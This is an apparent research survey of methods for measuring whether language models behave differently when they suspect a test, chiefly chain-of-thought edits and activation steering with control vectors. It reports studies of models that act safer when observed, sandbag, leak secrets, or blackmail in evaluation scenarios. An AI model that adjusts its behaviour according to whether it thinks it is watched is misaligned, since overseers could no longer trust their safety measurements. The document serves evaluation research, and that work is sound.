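An edit can change behaviour without changing what the model appears to believe. An added sentence interrupts the reasoning and makes it longer, and opening it with "Wait" signals a change of mind. To control for these effects, the evaluator also makes a placebo edit that has the same position, length and style but is not about tests, such as "Wait, the user might be writing this on a phone". The evaluator compares the two edited versions with each other rather than with the original. For a deletion, the placebo is to cut the reasoning off just before an unrelated sentence of similar length and let the model continue from there.

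Zhuang and Aranguri did not include a placebo of this kind. All twelve insertions produced refusal rates above the 42.3% in the original transcripts, but some of that increase could come from the interruption. The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 52 transcripts. Comparisons between the wordings are more reliable, since every inserted sentence had the same opening and position. The 22-point difference between the first and last rows of the table is therefore good evidence that what the model writes about a test can affect its behaviour, but it doesn't show how much the model's behaviour differs between tests and deployment.

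### Three studies with different results

The study most directly relevant to safety training is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models to consult rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the scenario was probably a test of alignment. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of the follow-up experiment, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate of covert actions and removing it raised the rate. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

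To estimate that part, an evaluator could remove the statements from both the original and the trained model. Suppose that covert actions then occurred in 14% of runs before training and 5% after. Training would have lowered the rate by 9 points without the help of stated awareness, compared with 12.6 points in the ordinary tests. (The 14% and 5% are invented.)

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*, found a similar effect on refusals. On FORTRESS, Kimi K2.5 refused more often when its reasoning stated that it was being tested. They sampled continuations from just before and just after the statement. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the results suggest that the statement itself caused the increase. Refusing is the desired response to these requests, so the statement makes the model look safer than it otherwise would.

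Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found much smaller effects when they inserted and removed statements about testing partway through the reasoning of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. Donnelly and colleagues describe the effects on the models' answers as small at most, and Jonnalagadda (2026) calls them limited in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*.

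### What might explain the disagreement

Results seem to differ between models. Zhuang and Aranguri tried Aranguri and Bloom's deletion method on Qwen3-32B, also with FORTRESS prompts, but could not reproduce the clear result from Kimi K2.5. Qwen3-32B kept writing new statements about being tested. Both models are open-weight, so open weights do not explain the difference.

The choice of benchmark probably matters too, because an edit can only change behaviour on requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. The 22-point difference between the two wordings was an average over 52 prompts. When Zhuang and Aranguri dropped the 26 prompts that contributed most, the average fell to 2.5 points, so half of the prompts accounted for about 94% of the total effect. Chance inflates this share somewhat, because ranking prompts by noisy estimates favours those whose effects were overestimated.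 Still, a benchmark of requests that a model almost always refuses or almost always answers would show a small effect, even if the model is quite sensitive to being tested on other requests.

The editing method itself could produce small effects, because the model may ignore an inserted sentence that it didn't write, and may write a deleted one again. Knecht and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that models don't act on their suspicions, even though insertion and deletion agree. However, the fixed sentences that Zhuang and Aranguri inserted were also foreign to most of the transcripts and still had large effects, so inserting foreign text doesn't always produce a small effect.

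Differences between models and between prompts are the best-supported explanations, and the editing method may also contribute. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to make identical edits to the reasoning of Kimi K2.5 and the models Knecht and colleagues used, on the same prompts. They would also need to measure the same outcome, because suspicion of being tested may affect covert actions, refusals and changed answers differently.

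### When a deleted thought returns

Zhuang and Aranguri measured how often deletion fails in Qwen3-32B. Using transcripts from 44 of the prompts, they sampled ten continuations from just before the statement about testing and ten from just after it. In 66% of the continuations that started before the statement, the model again wrote a statement about testing. More than half of these statements appeared in the first sentence of the continuation. The prompt and the earlier reasoning evidently already contained whatever led the model to mention a test.

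Their published counts give these rates of compliance with the harmful requests:

| What the model thought the user was testing | Statement kept | Statement deleted | Deleted and did not return | Share that returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its abilities | 54.5% | 54.3% | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| Its limits | 25.4% | 26.5% | 32.8% | 69.3% |

Comparing the runs that kept the statement with those in which it never returned gives effects of 12.6 and 7.4 points, but these may not be effects of the statement alone, because the runs in the second group were not chosen at random. The model may already have been more likely to comply in those runs, which would also make it less likely to consider that it was being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri drew no causal conclusions from runs sorted in this way.

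Comparing all the runs with and without the deletion avoids the selection, and the effects shrink to −0.2 and +1.1 points. These figures understate what the statement does, because most of the "deleted" transcripts end up containing one anyway. Let $y_{\text{del}}$ and $y_{\text{kept}}$ be the rates of the unwanted behaviour with the statement deleted and kept, and $q$ the share of deletions after which it returns. The corrected effect is

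$$E = \frac{y_{\text{del}} - y_{\text{kept}}}{1-q}.$$

For statements about testing the model's limits, the corrected figure is 1.1 / 0.307, or about 3.6 points. For statements about its abilities, it is −0.5. Medical researchers use the same correction when some patients in a trial do not take their assigned treatment. The correction assumes that the deletion affects behaviour only through the presence of a statement, and that any statement that reappears after deletion has the same effect as the original. The result applies only to runs where a deletion would succeed.

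Dividing by $1-q$ also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the 3.6-point effect runs from about 0.8 to 6.4 points, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the similarity between continuations of the same transcript. The effect is small compared with the 45-point awareness contrast for such statements in the unedited transcripts, so the statement appears to be mostly a by-product of whatever makes Qwen3-32B refuse, as Feng and colleagues found for QwQ-32B.

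To measure $q$, the evaluator runs the awareness grader on the text after the cut and counts the flags. If the grader misses some returning thoughts about being tested, $q$ will be too low and the corrected effect too small. The evaluator should calculate $q$ separately for each kind of statement and each checkpoint, since a single average can hide large differences. Using the model's output probabilities to estimate $q$ may take less compute. Aranguri uses them to estimate how likely a model is to write a sentence about being tested, which would detect the thought if it returns immediately but could miss it if it returns later.

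If $q$ is close to 1, the correction is useless because it divides a tiny difference by a tiny number. In that case, the evaluator can remove the thought repeatedly. Macar and colleagues resample the reasoning each time the deleted content reappears, and define the content's resilience as the number of rounds needed to keep it out. In their blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the decision more. Repeated resampling does not fully solve the selection problem, because it favours lines of thought in which the idea doesn't come up. Its result is most convincing when it roughly agrees with the corrected effect.

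### When the model treats the edit as foreign

Models sometimes abandon reasoning they did not write. Wang and colleagues collected 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They planted reasoning in favour of the option the model did not usually choose. Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference, or at least hedged, in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases, it did not identify the planted text as foreign when asked, so relying only on its answers about the text would have missed much of the resistance.

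Noticing an edit and resisting it seem to depend on different things. A mismatch in style mainly made models more likely to recognise the edited text as foreign, while a conflict with their usual preference mainly made them more likely to abandon the edited text. Imitating the model's style may therefore hide the edit without making the model act on it.

If a model disregards an inserted statement that it is being tested, its behaviour will barely change, and an evaluator could mistake this for indifference to tests. If the inserted statement says the model is deployed, a model that notices the tampering has a new reason to suspect a test, because tampered reasoning is a fairly strong sign of an experiment. A placebo edit in the same style would give the model the same reason for suspicion, so comparing the two edits should remove some of this effect.

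Evaluators cannot rely on models to point out that their reasoning has been edited. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier messages in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement. After the experiment, the evaluator can ask the model whether the reasoning was its own, and should ask the same about unedited transcripts to learn how often it wrongly says no. Opus 4.5 never made this mistake in the preference experiment, and it detected 95% of the planted reasoning when the researchers used their strongest method of asking.

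### When the belief remains without the words

A model may go on acting as though it were in a test even if it accepts the edited reasoning and never repeats the deleted statement that it is being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied model organisms trained to write more Python type hints in tests than in deployment. They resampled the reasoning until their grader found no mention of a test. In an organism built from Nvidia's Nemotron, type hints were still 7.0 points more common in test-like contexts. In a smaller one built from Qwen3.5, the remaining difference was 65.3 points.

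Deleting a model's mentions of being tested may thus remove most of its response to tests or very little of it. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* examined model organisms with the same trained habit and found that, by default, they mentioned a test in nearly all the cases where they acted on one. When told to answer immediately, without reasoning, they acted on it without mentioning it. Whether a model needs to state its suspicion before acting on it may therefore depend on how much reasoning the task and the instructions allow. When a model doesn't reason, or its reasoning doesn't mention tests, evaluators have nothing to edit and must intervene on activations instead.

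### Reading a null result after invariance training

Suppose deleting statements about a test raises misbehaviour by 8 points before invariance training and by 1 point after it, and the deleted thought returns in 20% of runs before training and 80% after. Dividing each effect by the share of runs in which the thought stayed deleted gives corrected effects of 8 / 0.8 = 10 points and 1 / 0.2 = 5 points. The training therefore removed half of the effect, not the seven-eighths implied by the uncorrected figures.

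If the training has instead taught the model not to mention tests, the evaluator will find few statements to delete, and those few may come from unusual runs. The evaluator can still insert statements, but the results become hard to interpret. If the model already recognises every test without saying so, a sentence stating that it is being tested adds no information, and its behaviour will not change. The evaluator would see the same result if the model behaved the same whether or not it believed it was being tested. The inserted sentence may also be less like the trained model's own reasoning, since the model no longer writes such sentences.

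Further edits can help tell these cases apart. The evaluator can insert the statement into replays of real deployment conversations, where the model is less likely to already suspect a test. If the model then behaves better than it does after a placebo, its behavior depends on whether it believes it is being tested. If nothing changes, the evaluator should also insert an ordinary fact that ought to change the response, such as that a file the model is about to delete has no backup. A model that ignores this fact is probably ignoring insertions in general, so the null result is weak evidence about how believing it is being tested affects it.

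Another option is to state in the prompt whether the model is being tested. Jonnalagadda studied the effect of such explicit instructions, treating it as a separate question from editing the reasoning. A claim in the prompt comes from someone else, so the model has no reason to reject it as a thought it never had. The model may still disbelieve the claim, and a statement that the conversation is real can itself look like part of a test.

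## Steering the model's activations so that it acts as if deployed

Editing the chain of thought can only remove a suspicion the model has put into words. Steering instead changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at every layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to being tested and push the activations away from it while the model takes a test. If the model then misbehaves more often, it may have been holding back because it recognized the test.

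Steering leaves the task's wording unchanged, and researchers can use it on models that never mention tests. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. Its main weakness is that it can change other things besides the model's apparent belief that it is deployed, such as how readily the model refuses requests.

### Building a steering vector

The usual recipe subtracts one average from another. Researchers write pairs of prompts, one describing deployment and the other a test. Heidari and colleagues used the pairs described earlier, which announce either a real user or an AI evaluator. Let $x_i^+$ be the deployment prompt of pair $i$, $x_i^-$ the test prompt, and $a_\ell(x)$ the activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of prompt $x$. The direction is

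$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\big).$$

Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, and averaging reduces the effect of differences specific to one pair. But any difference that appears in the same way in every pair stays in the vector. For example, if every test prompt were more formal than its counterpart, the vector would also include formality.

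To steer, they scale $v_\ell$ to length 1, written $\hat v_\ell$, and add it to the activations as the model reads and writes:

$$\tilde a_\ell = a_\ell + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat v_\ell,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer on a reference set of prompts and $\alpha$ is the strength. A strength of 0.2 adds a push one-fifth as long as a typical activation. With this choice of sign, a positive strength pushes towards deployment and a negative one towards a test.

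Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text, and researchers label it accordingly. They can add the feature's vector $d$ at strength $\lambda$, so that $\tilde a_\ell = a_\ell + \lambda d$, or use a negative strength to suppress the feature. This method needs no contrasting prompts, but it depends on the label, which is a guess based on examples of text that activate the feature.

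### Choosing the layer and strength

An evaluator who tries many settings and reports the one with the most misbehaviour will find an effect where there is none. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever anyone adds to its activations. If the evaluator tries ten layers at five strengths each, with 200 runs per setting, the highest of the 50 rates will typically be nearly 9%. The choice therefore has to rest on something other than the safety result:

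1. Choose layers where the direction separates test prompts from deployment prompts that played no part in building it.
2. On calibration prompts from outside the safety test, raise the strength until measured awareness falls, and stop before ordinary abilities suffer.
3. Write down the vectors, layers and strengths, then run the safety test.

A direction can separate test prompts from deployment prompts well at a layer where steering with it has little effect. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found the best separation at layers 23 and 24 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but steering with the direction they chose there barely changed the behaviour they were studying. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) chose some of the last layers of their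 models because changes there had the largest effect on stated awareness. Neither team used the safety outcome to choose layers, but Abdelnabi and Salem also checked that steering at their layers changed stated awareness.

The calibration prompts should resemble the safety test. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat can be far too strong or too weak for agents. An evaluator can still search many settings for the worst case, provided they run the same search on the control vectors described below.

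### Recovering known deployment behaviour

The clearest evidence that steering can work comes from a model whose deployment behaviour the researchers already knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write Python type hints when it is being tested. They trained it in two stages meant to mimic how such a habit could arise naturally.

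The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on documents about the model itself. According to these documents, it uses type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and it knows that a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then used expert iteration to train the model to use type hints in evaluation settings. This meant repeatedly sampling many responses, keeping those that showed this behaviour and training the model on them. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in test contexts than in deployment contexts.

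The steering vector came from the original model, before either stage of training. With the vector added during tests, the trained model acted as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue.

The vector came from the original model, which had not yet learned to connect tests with type hints, so the vector could not have contained that connection. The result suggests that the habit depended on a representation of testing that existed before the training. It also suggests that a developer worried that later training has taught a model to hide its awareness of being tested could take the vector from an earlier checkpoint.

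However, type hints have nothing to do with refusal or caution, so the experiment could not show whether the same vector would make a model less careful about harmful requests. That is the main concern when evaluators use steering in safety tests. Vectors may also work less well in other models. In another model organism, Donnelly and colleagues found them less effective than a sentence in the prompt.

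### Steering in Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic has steered several Claude models while assessing them before release. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, its researchers used two kinds of vector on Sonnet 4.5. Some came from features related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety" that became active more often as post-training went on. Others came from contrasting prompts, such as one saying the scenario is fictional and another saying it is real. These vectors made the model mention tests less often. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a secondhand account, reports that Sonnet 4.5 gave misaligned responses 0% of the time without steering and 8% of the time with it.

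The effect of a steering vector depends heavily on the prompts used to build it. For example, a vector built from prompts that contrast fiction with reality could, when steering towards "real", make the model think that its actions have consequences, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. More misbehaviour under that vector would be worrying, because a model that believes the consequences are real should be more careful.

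Steering hardly changed Opus 4.5's behaviour, but it increased misbehaviour again in Opus 4.6, according to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary on the model's system card. The largest increases were in cooperating with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The model may have been refusing such requests partly because they looked like tests, or the steering vector may have weakened refusal directly, which would also produce these increases.

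The same steering can affect two models differently for reasons unrelated to testing, so each result needs its own controls. The three results therefore do not show that the observation gap closed in Opus 4.5 and reopened in Opus 4.6.

### When suppressing awareness makes a model safer

Abdelnabi and Salem found that a model can behave better or worse when it recognises a test, although evaluators usually worry that it will behave better. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one version naming a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one. A grader labelled passages from three models' reasoning by whether they showed awareness of being tested. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of passage apart, and it was right 93–95% of the time.

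They built the classifier's direction into the model's weights instead of adding it to the activations. In each model, they added a multiple of the direction to the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with it. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, each in two versions, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each model complied, where a model counted as complying if it called the document tool with some content.

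| Model | Institution | Unedited | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7 | 53.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5 | 68.0 | 42.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0 | 9.4 | 27.5 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied less often when the edit suppressed their awareness of being tested and more often when it increased that awareness. Compliance is the unwanted behaviour here, so a test would make these two models look worse than they are in deployment. A likely reason is that a model that recognises a test may believe that someone is judging its response or that nothing real is at stake, and the edits changed both beliefs. A model has less reason to refuse to forge a university transcript if it believes the university doesn't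 exist. Suppressing awareness in QwQ also reduced the share of responses that treated the scenario as hypothetical, from 32.0% to 7.3%.

In Qwen3, by contrast, suppressing awareness roughly doubled compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that hidden reasoning about tests had been making it comply less. The edit may also have weakened refusal, because the direction could partly represent refusing. In the data used to train Qwen3's classifier, the model had complied in 14.5% of cases with an "aware" passage and 46.1% of those with an "unaware" one. Weakened refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because QwQ's data had a similar imbalance but its compliance fell.

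They report no random edits of the same size, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The two kinds of edit also differed in maximum strength, which was 0.35 for suppressing awareness and 0.07 for increasing it. The results also depend on the outcome measured. When a grader judged whether the models carried out harmful writing requests, the edits made no significant difference.

### Comparing the awareness vector with others

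Any sufficiently strong push disturbs a model, so the evaluator has to know how much misbehaviour an irrelevant push of the same size would cause. Let $r(v)$ be the rate of misbehaviour in a test under the awareness vector $v$, $r(0)$ the rate without steering, and $r(u_j)$ the rate under control vector $j$ of $m$. The estimated effect of awareness is the change under the awareness vector minus the average change under the controls:

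$$S = \big[r(v) - r(0)\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[r(u_j) - r(0)\big] = r(v) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(u_j).$$

The unsteered rate $r(0)$ cancels out, but the evaluator should still report it, because a large difference between $r(0)$ and the average rate under the controls means that steering of any kind disturbs the model.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs without steering and 12% under the awareness vector. Under 20 control vectors, the rate averages 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points across vectors. The estimate $S$ is the difference between 12% and 6%, or 6 points, rather than the 8-point difference from the unsteered rate. If the awareness vector acted like another control vector, $S$ would typically vary by $2\sqrt{1 + 1/20}$, or about 2 points, so 6 would be surprising. It would not be surprising if the standard deviation among the controls were 5 points.

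A simpler check is to rank the vectors by the rate each produces. If the awareness vector behaves like the $m$ controls, it has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of producing the highest rate. An evaluator therefore needs at least 19 controls for a top rank to be significant at the 5% level.

Comparing a steering vector with only one random vector is nearly worthless. A commenter on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios with a single random vector of the same length as the post's vector. The model leaked secrets in 94% of runs at a strength of −0.3 and 48% at +0.3, so reversing the random vector's sign changed the rate by 46 percentage points. At a strength of 0.1 the difference was 16 points, so weaker steering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

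Vectors unrelated to testing can have effects just as large. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5 in the blackmail scenario, steering all layers at once. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that a vector built from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as one built to suppress awareness of being tested. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being tested.

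Smith concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, but this seems wrong. Evaluators need to know how much the effects of these vectors vary, because the variation shows how large an effect can be without any connection to testing. Vectors made from unrelated contrasts are probably also a stricter control than random vectors, since they point in directions that the model actually uses.

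A control can also change the model's awareness of evaluation, as the remarks about tests under the bookshelf vector suggest, and subtracting its effect then removes part of what the evaluator wants to measure. This may be common. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of evaluation about as much as steering with features related to scheming. An evaluator can remove each control's component along the awareness direction, measure awareness under every control, and report the estimate with and without the controls that changed awareness.

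Nguyen and colleagues included controls from the start. They told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore it, and measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}.$$

Steering with the direction that separated tests from deployment recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The researchers also tried 15 features from a sparse autoencoder: five related to deception, underperformance or evaluation, five related to truthfulness and expertise, and five unrelated features. The best feature recovered 25%, which raises accuracy to about 26%. But an unrelated feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, and a feature for performing as well as possible had no significant effect.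 The researchers could not tell whether steering had changed what the model believed or had only added noise in a direction that helped.

A sentence in the prompt telling the model it was deployed recovered 83%. The weak result for steering may be little evidence about awareness, because the model had been told to underperform and didn't need to recognise a test to do so.

### When the vector weakens refusal

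A steering vector that overlaps with the model's refusal direction can reduce refusals directly, whether or not it changes the model's belief that it is being tested. Feng and colleagues criticise earlier steering work for not ruling this out. Some of the test-related neurons they found in QwQ-32B push the model towards words such as "test" and "probe", and others towards "refuse" and "avoid". Only 3 of the 147 sentences they used contained explicit refusal wording, so careless sentence selection doesn't explain the overlap.

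To separate the two effects, they changed what the intervention was allowed to do. Let $\Delta$ be the change that holding the neurons at their ordinary average makes to a layer's output, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction with length 1. They subtracted the part of the change that lies along that direction:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

This is how they traced about half of the lost refusals to the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. An evaluator can likewise remove the refusal component from a steering vector before adding the vector to the model's activations.

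The corrected result may be wrong. Recognising a test may make a model refuse by activating this same direction, in which case the correction removes part of the real effect. If the overlap is accidental, the uncorrected result exaggerates the effect. Reporting both results shows how much the conclusion depends on whether the overlap is accidental.

Another check is to apply the vector where it should have no effect. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that could recognise when one statement follows from another but never when two statements contradict each other. A steering vector seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to problems the model got wrong. When they applied it to problems the model already answered with 99.6% accuracy, accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the vector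 had simply pushed the model towards answering "contradiction".

Replays of deployment conversations can help check whether a steering vector does more than remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The model should rarely suspect a test in these replays, so a vector that only removes suspicion should change its behaviour little. If steering raises misbehaviour by 6 points in tests and by 5 points on the same tasks in replays, most of the rise comes from other effects of the vector. However, the same pattern would appear if the model recognised the replays without saying so, so this check needs realistic replays.

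### When the output falls apart

Strong steering can leave the model unable to do the task. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and they excluded those combinations from their averages. That is sensible when studying whether steering works at all, but in a safety test, dropping broken responses can change the result. If 50 of 500 steered runs are unusable and 45 of the other 450 show misbehaviour, the rate is 10% if the evaluator drops the broken runs, 9% if they count as harmless and 19% if they all count as misbehaviour. An evaluator could also mistake confusion for malice, for example when an agent that has lost track of its task deletes the wrong file.

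Evaluators should report how many runs are unusable under the awareness vector and under each control, and run ordinary ability tests with steering on. They should also read long runs to the end, because small disturbances can build up over hundreds of steps in an agent's session. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all evaluations of steering use a single prompt and response, and mostly check harmfulness and refusal rather than whether the text makes sense.

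A steered model can pass an ability test even when steering has changed its character. The vector in *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* came from 270 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. Steering in either direction lowered scores on competition maths only slightly. But steering towards the script made the model more willing to let a person die in one of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, more inclined to seek power in text games, and less agreeable. In the commenter's rerun, agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 on a 100-point scale, but was 78 with the random vector.

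The post's explanation is that the vector moves the model towards a different persona that treats the task as a game to exploit. If an awareness vector did something similar, the misbehaviour it revealed might never occur in deployment. Evaluators can test for this by measuring traits with no obvious connection to being tested, and by checking whether a realistic prompt that conveys the same belief has the same effect.

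### When only the mentions disappear

Steering reliably stops models from mentioning tests, but they may still recognise them. Abdelnabi and Salem edited three models that had mentioned tests in 7–23% of their responses to a benchmark of harmful requests. After the edits, none of the models mentioned tests. The Opus 4.5 result also leaves open whether the model stopped recognising tests or only stopped mentioning them.

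An evaluator can use a probe on the activations to check whether steering has lowered the model's awareness of being tested. The probe must be trained on different prompts from those used to find the steering direction, and it must read a later layer. If the evaluator subtracts a direction at some layer and then measures the activations along that same direction, the score falls whether or not the model's belief changes. To count as evidence that steering worked, the score must also fall further than it does under the controls.

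Feng and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, using a probe built from a separate dataset. They recorded the probe's score on prompts before the model had started to reason, so that nothing the model had written could affect it. Holding 30,000 awareness neurons at their ordinary average lowered the score by 1.98, and doing the same to 30,000 random neurons in the same layers lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the fall therefore came from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones. The rest suggests that the intervention weakened the internal signal, if the probe measures recognition.

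Evaluators can also show the steered model a mixture of test and deployment transcripts and ask it which are tests. If it still tells them apart as well as before, the vector has probably only stopped it from saying when it thinks it is being tested. If it labels every transcript as deployment, the result is less clear, because the vector may have changed the model's answers without changing its judgement.

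Steering may itself give the model a new reason to suspect a test. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports, among its less certain results, that the steered model sometimes guessed surprisingly accurately which vector the researchers were adding. In a chess task where it could cheat, strong steering towards a human grader led the model to describe the game as a test of honesty. Control vectors help account for suspicion caused by steering in general, since the model could notice those too, but not for suspicion caused by the meaning of the awareness vector.

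### When different vectors disagree

Each way of wording a prompt that announces a test gives a somewhat different vector. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measured these differences in ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. It paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of deployment, keeping the tasks identical, which gave 36 directions per model.

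Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Pairs built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, while 40% was specific to the description of the test and 32% to the description of deployment.

Averaging over wordings brings the vectors closer together. Suppose that all vectors have the same length and that any two from different wordings have similarity $\rho$. The similarity between the averages of two separate sets of $k$ vectors is then

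$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}.$$

With $\rho = 0.37$, two evaluators who each use a single wording get vectors with a similarity of 0.37. If each averages ten wordings, the similarity rises to about 0.85. The average can still contain something irrelevant that all the wordings share. In the same work, a direction with no information about evaluation recovered a substantial part of the published separation scores, because test and deployment prompts also differ in surface form. An evaluator should therefore also build a control vector from prompts that differ only in format and length.

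Even a vector with a clear label can combine several ideas. The commenter on the automated-grading post pointed out that the post's prompts changed both who judges the answer and whether the judge rewards correctness or overall quality. When the commenter separated these, the vector was a roughly even mix of the two. At a strength of −0.3, the model leaked secrets in 82% of runs when steered with the part about who judges, and in 38% when steered with the part about what the judge rewards.

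An awareness vector could mix "someone is grading this", "this isn't real" and "this is about safety". The GLM-5 study tried vectors that change what the model thinks the test is for, and its preliminary results suggest that they work at least as well as trying to suppress awareness altogether. Evaluators should report the result for every vector they planned to use. If only one vector out of six raises misbehaviour, they need to find out how it differs from the others before treating its result as the model's deployment behaviour.

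### When training moves the representation

Invariance training may change how the model represents being tested, so that a steering vector built before the training no longer affects the model. An evaluator comparing checkpoints from before and after the training could mistake this for evidence that the training worked.

Ordinary post-training seems to change the steering vector's direction very little once the model has learned to follow instructions. Heidari and colleagues built the vector at four stages of training for two sizes of Olmo 3. The vectors from supervised fine-tuning onwards had a similarity of at least 0.998 to one another. Their similarity to the base model's vector was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Hua and colleagues' vector also still worked after two stages of training.

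None of this training was meant to remove the representation, though some invariance training is. For example, if developers used ACT to make the model ignore signs of a test, the training could shrink or rotate the direction that the vector relies on.

Even when the direction is stable across training, the same vector at the same layer and strength can have a stronger effect on one checkpoint than on another. In Olmo 3, steering towards a test had a larger effect on what the model said at each successive stage of training, and the effect was concentrated in fewer layers. Feng and colleagues also found more awareness neurons after Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning than before it.

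The evaluator should build a new vector from each checkpoint, choose its layer and strength again by the same rule, and test both the old and the new vector on the trained model. In this invented example, every figure is the estimate $S$ after subtracting the controls:

| | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 points | – |
| After training | 1 point | 6 points |

Steering with the new vector shows that most of the effect remains after the training and that the representation has moved. With the old vector alone, the training would seem to have removed seven-eighths of the effect.

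If the new vector also has no effect on behaviour, the evaluator has to check that it still changes the model's awareness of being tested. One way is to replay deployment conversations and use the reversed vector to push the trained model towards believing that it is being tested. If an independent probe detects the change and behaviour stays within the equivalence margin, that is fairly good evidence that the model's behaviour no longer depends on the belief. If the probe detects no change, the vector may have missed the model's representation of being tested, and the evaluator can't tell from the unchanged behaviour whether the training succeeded.

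## Testing the methods on models whose gap is known

A steering or editing experiment that finds no observation gap may simply have missed one. Researchers can learn how often a method fails by trying it on model organisms whose gap they know. This is called calibration, and it takes four steps:

1. One team trains an organism to behave differently in tests and in deployment. It measures the true gap with cues that the organism reliably takes for one or the other.
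2. The same team prepares a similar model with no gap.
3. A second team receives both models without labels and estimates the gap in each with the method on trial.
4. The teams compare the estimates with the true gaps.

Recovery is the estimated gap divided by the true gap:

$$R = \frac{\hat G}{G}.$$

A recovery of 1 means the method found the whole gap, 0 means it found none of it, and a negative value means it got the direction wrong. The ratio is undefined for a model without a gap, so the test must also measure the method's false-alarm rate, the share of gap-free models in which it reports a gap outside the equivalence margin. Without this rate, a method that reports a 5-point gap in every model would look perfect when tested on an organism with a 5-point gap.

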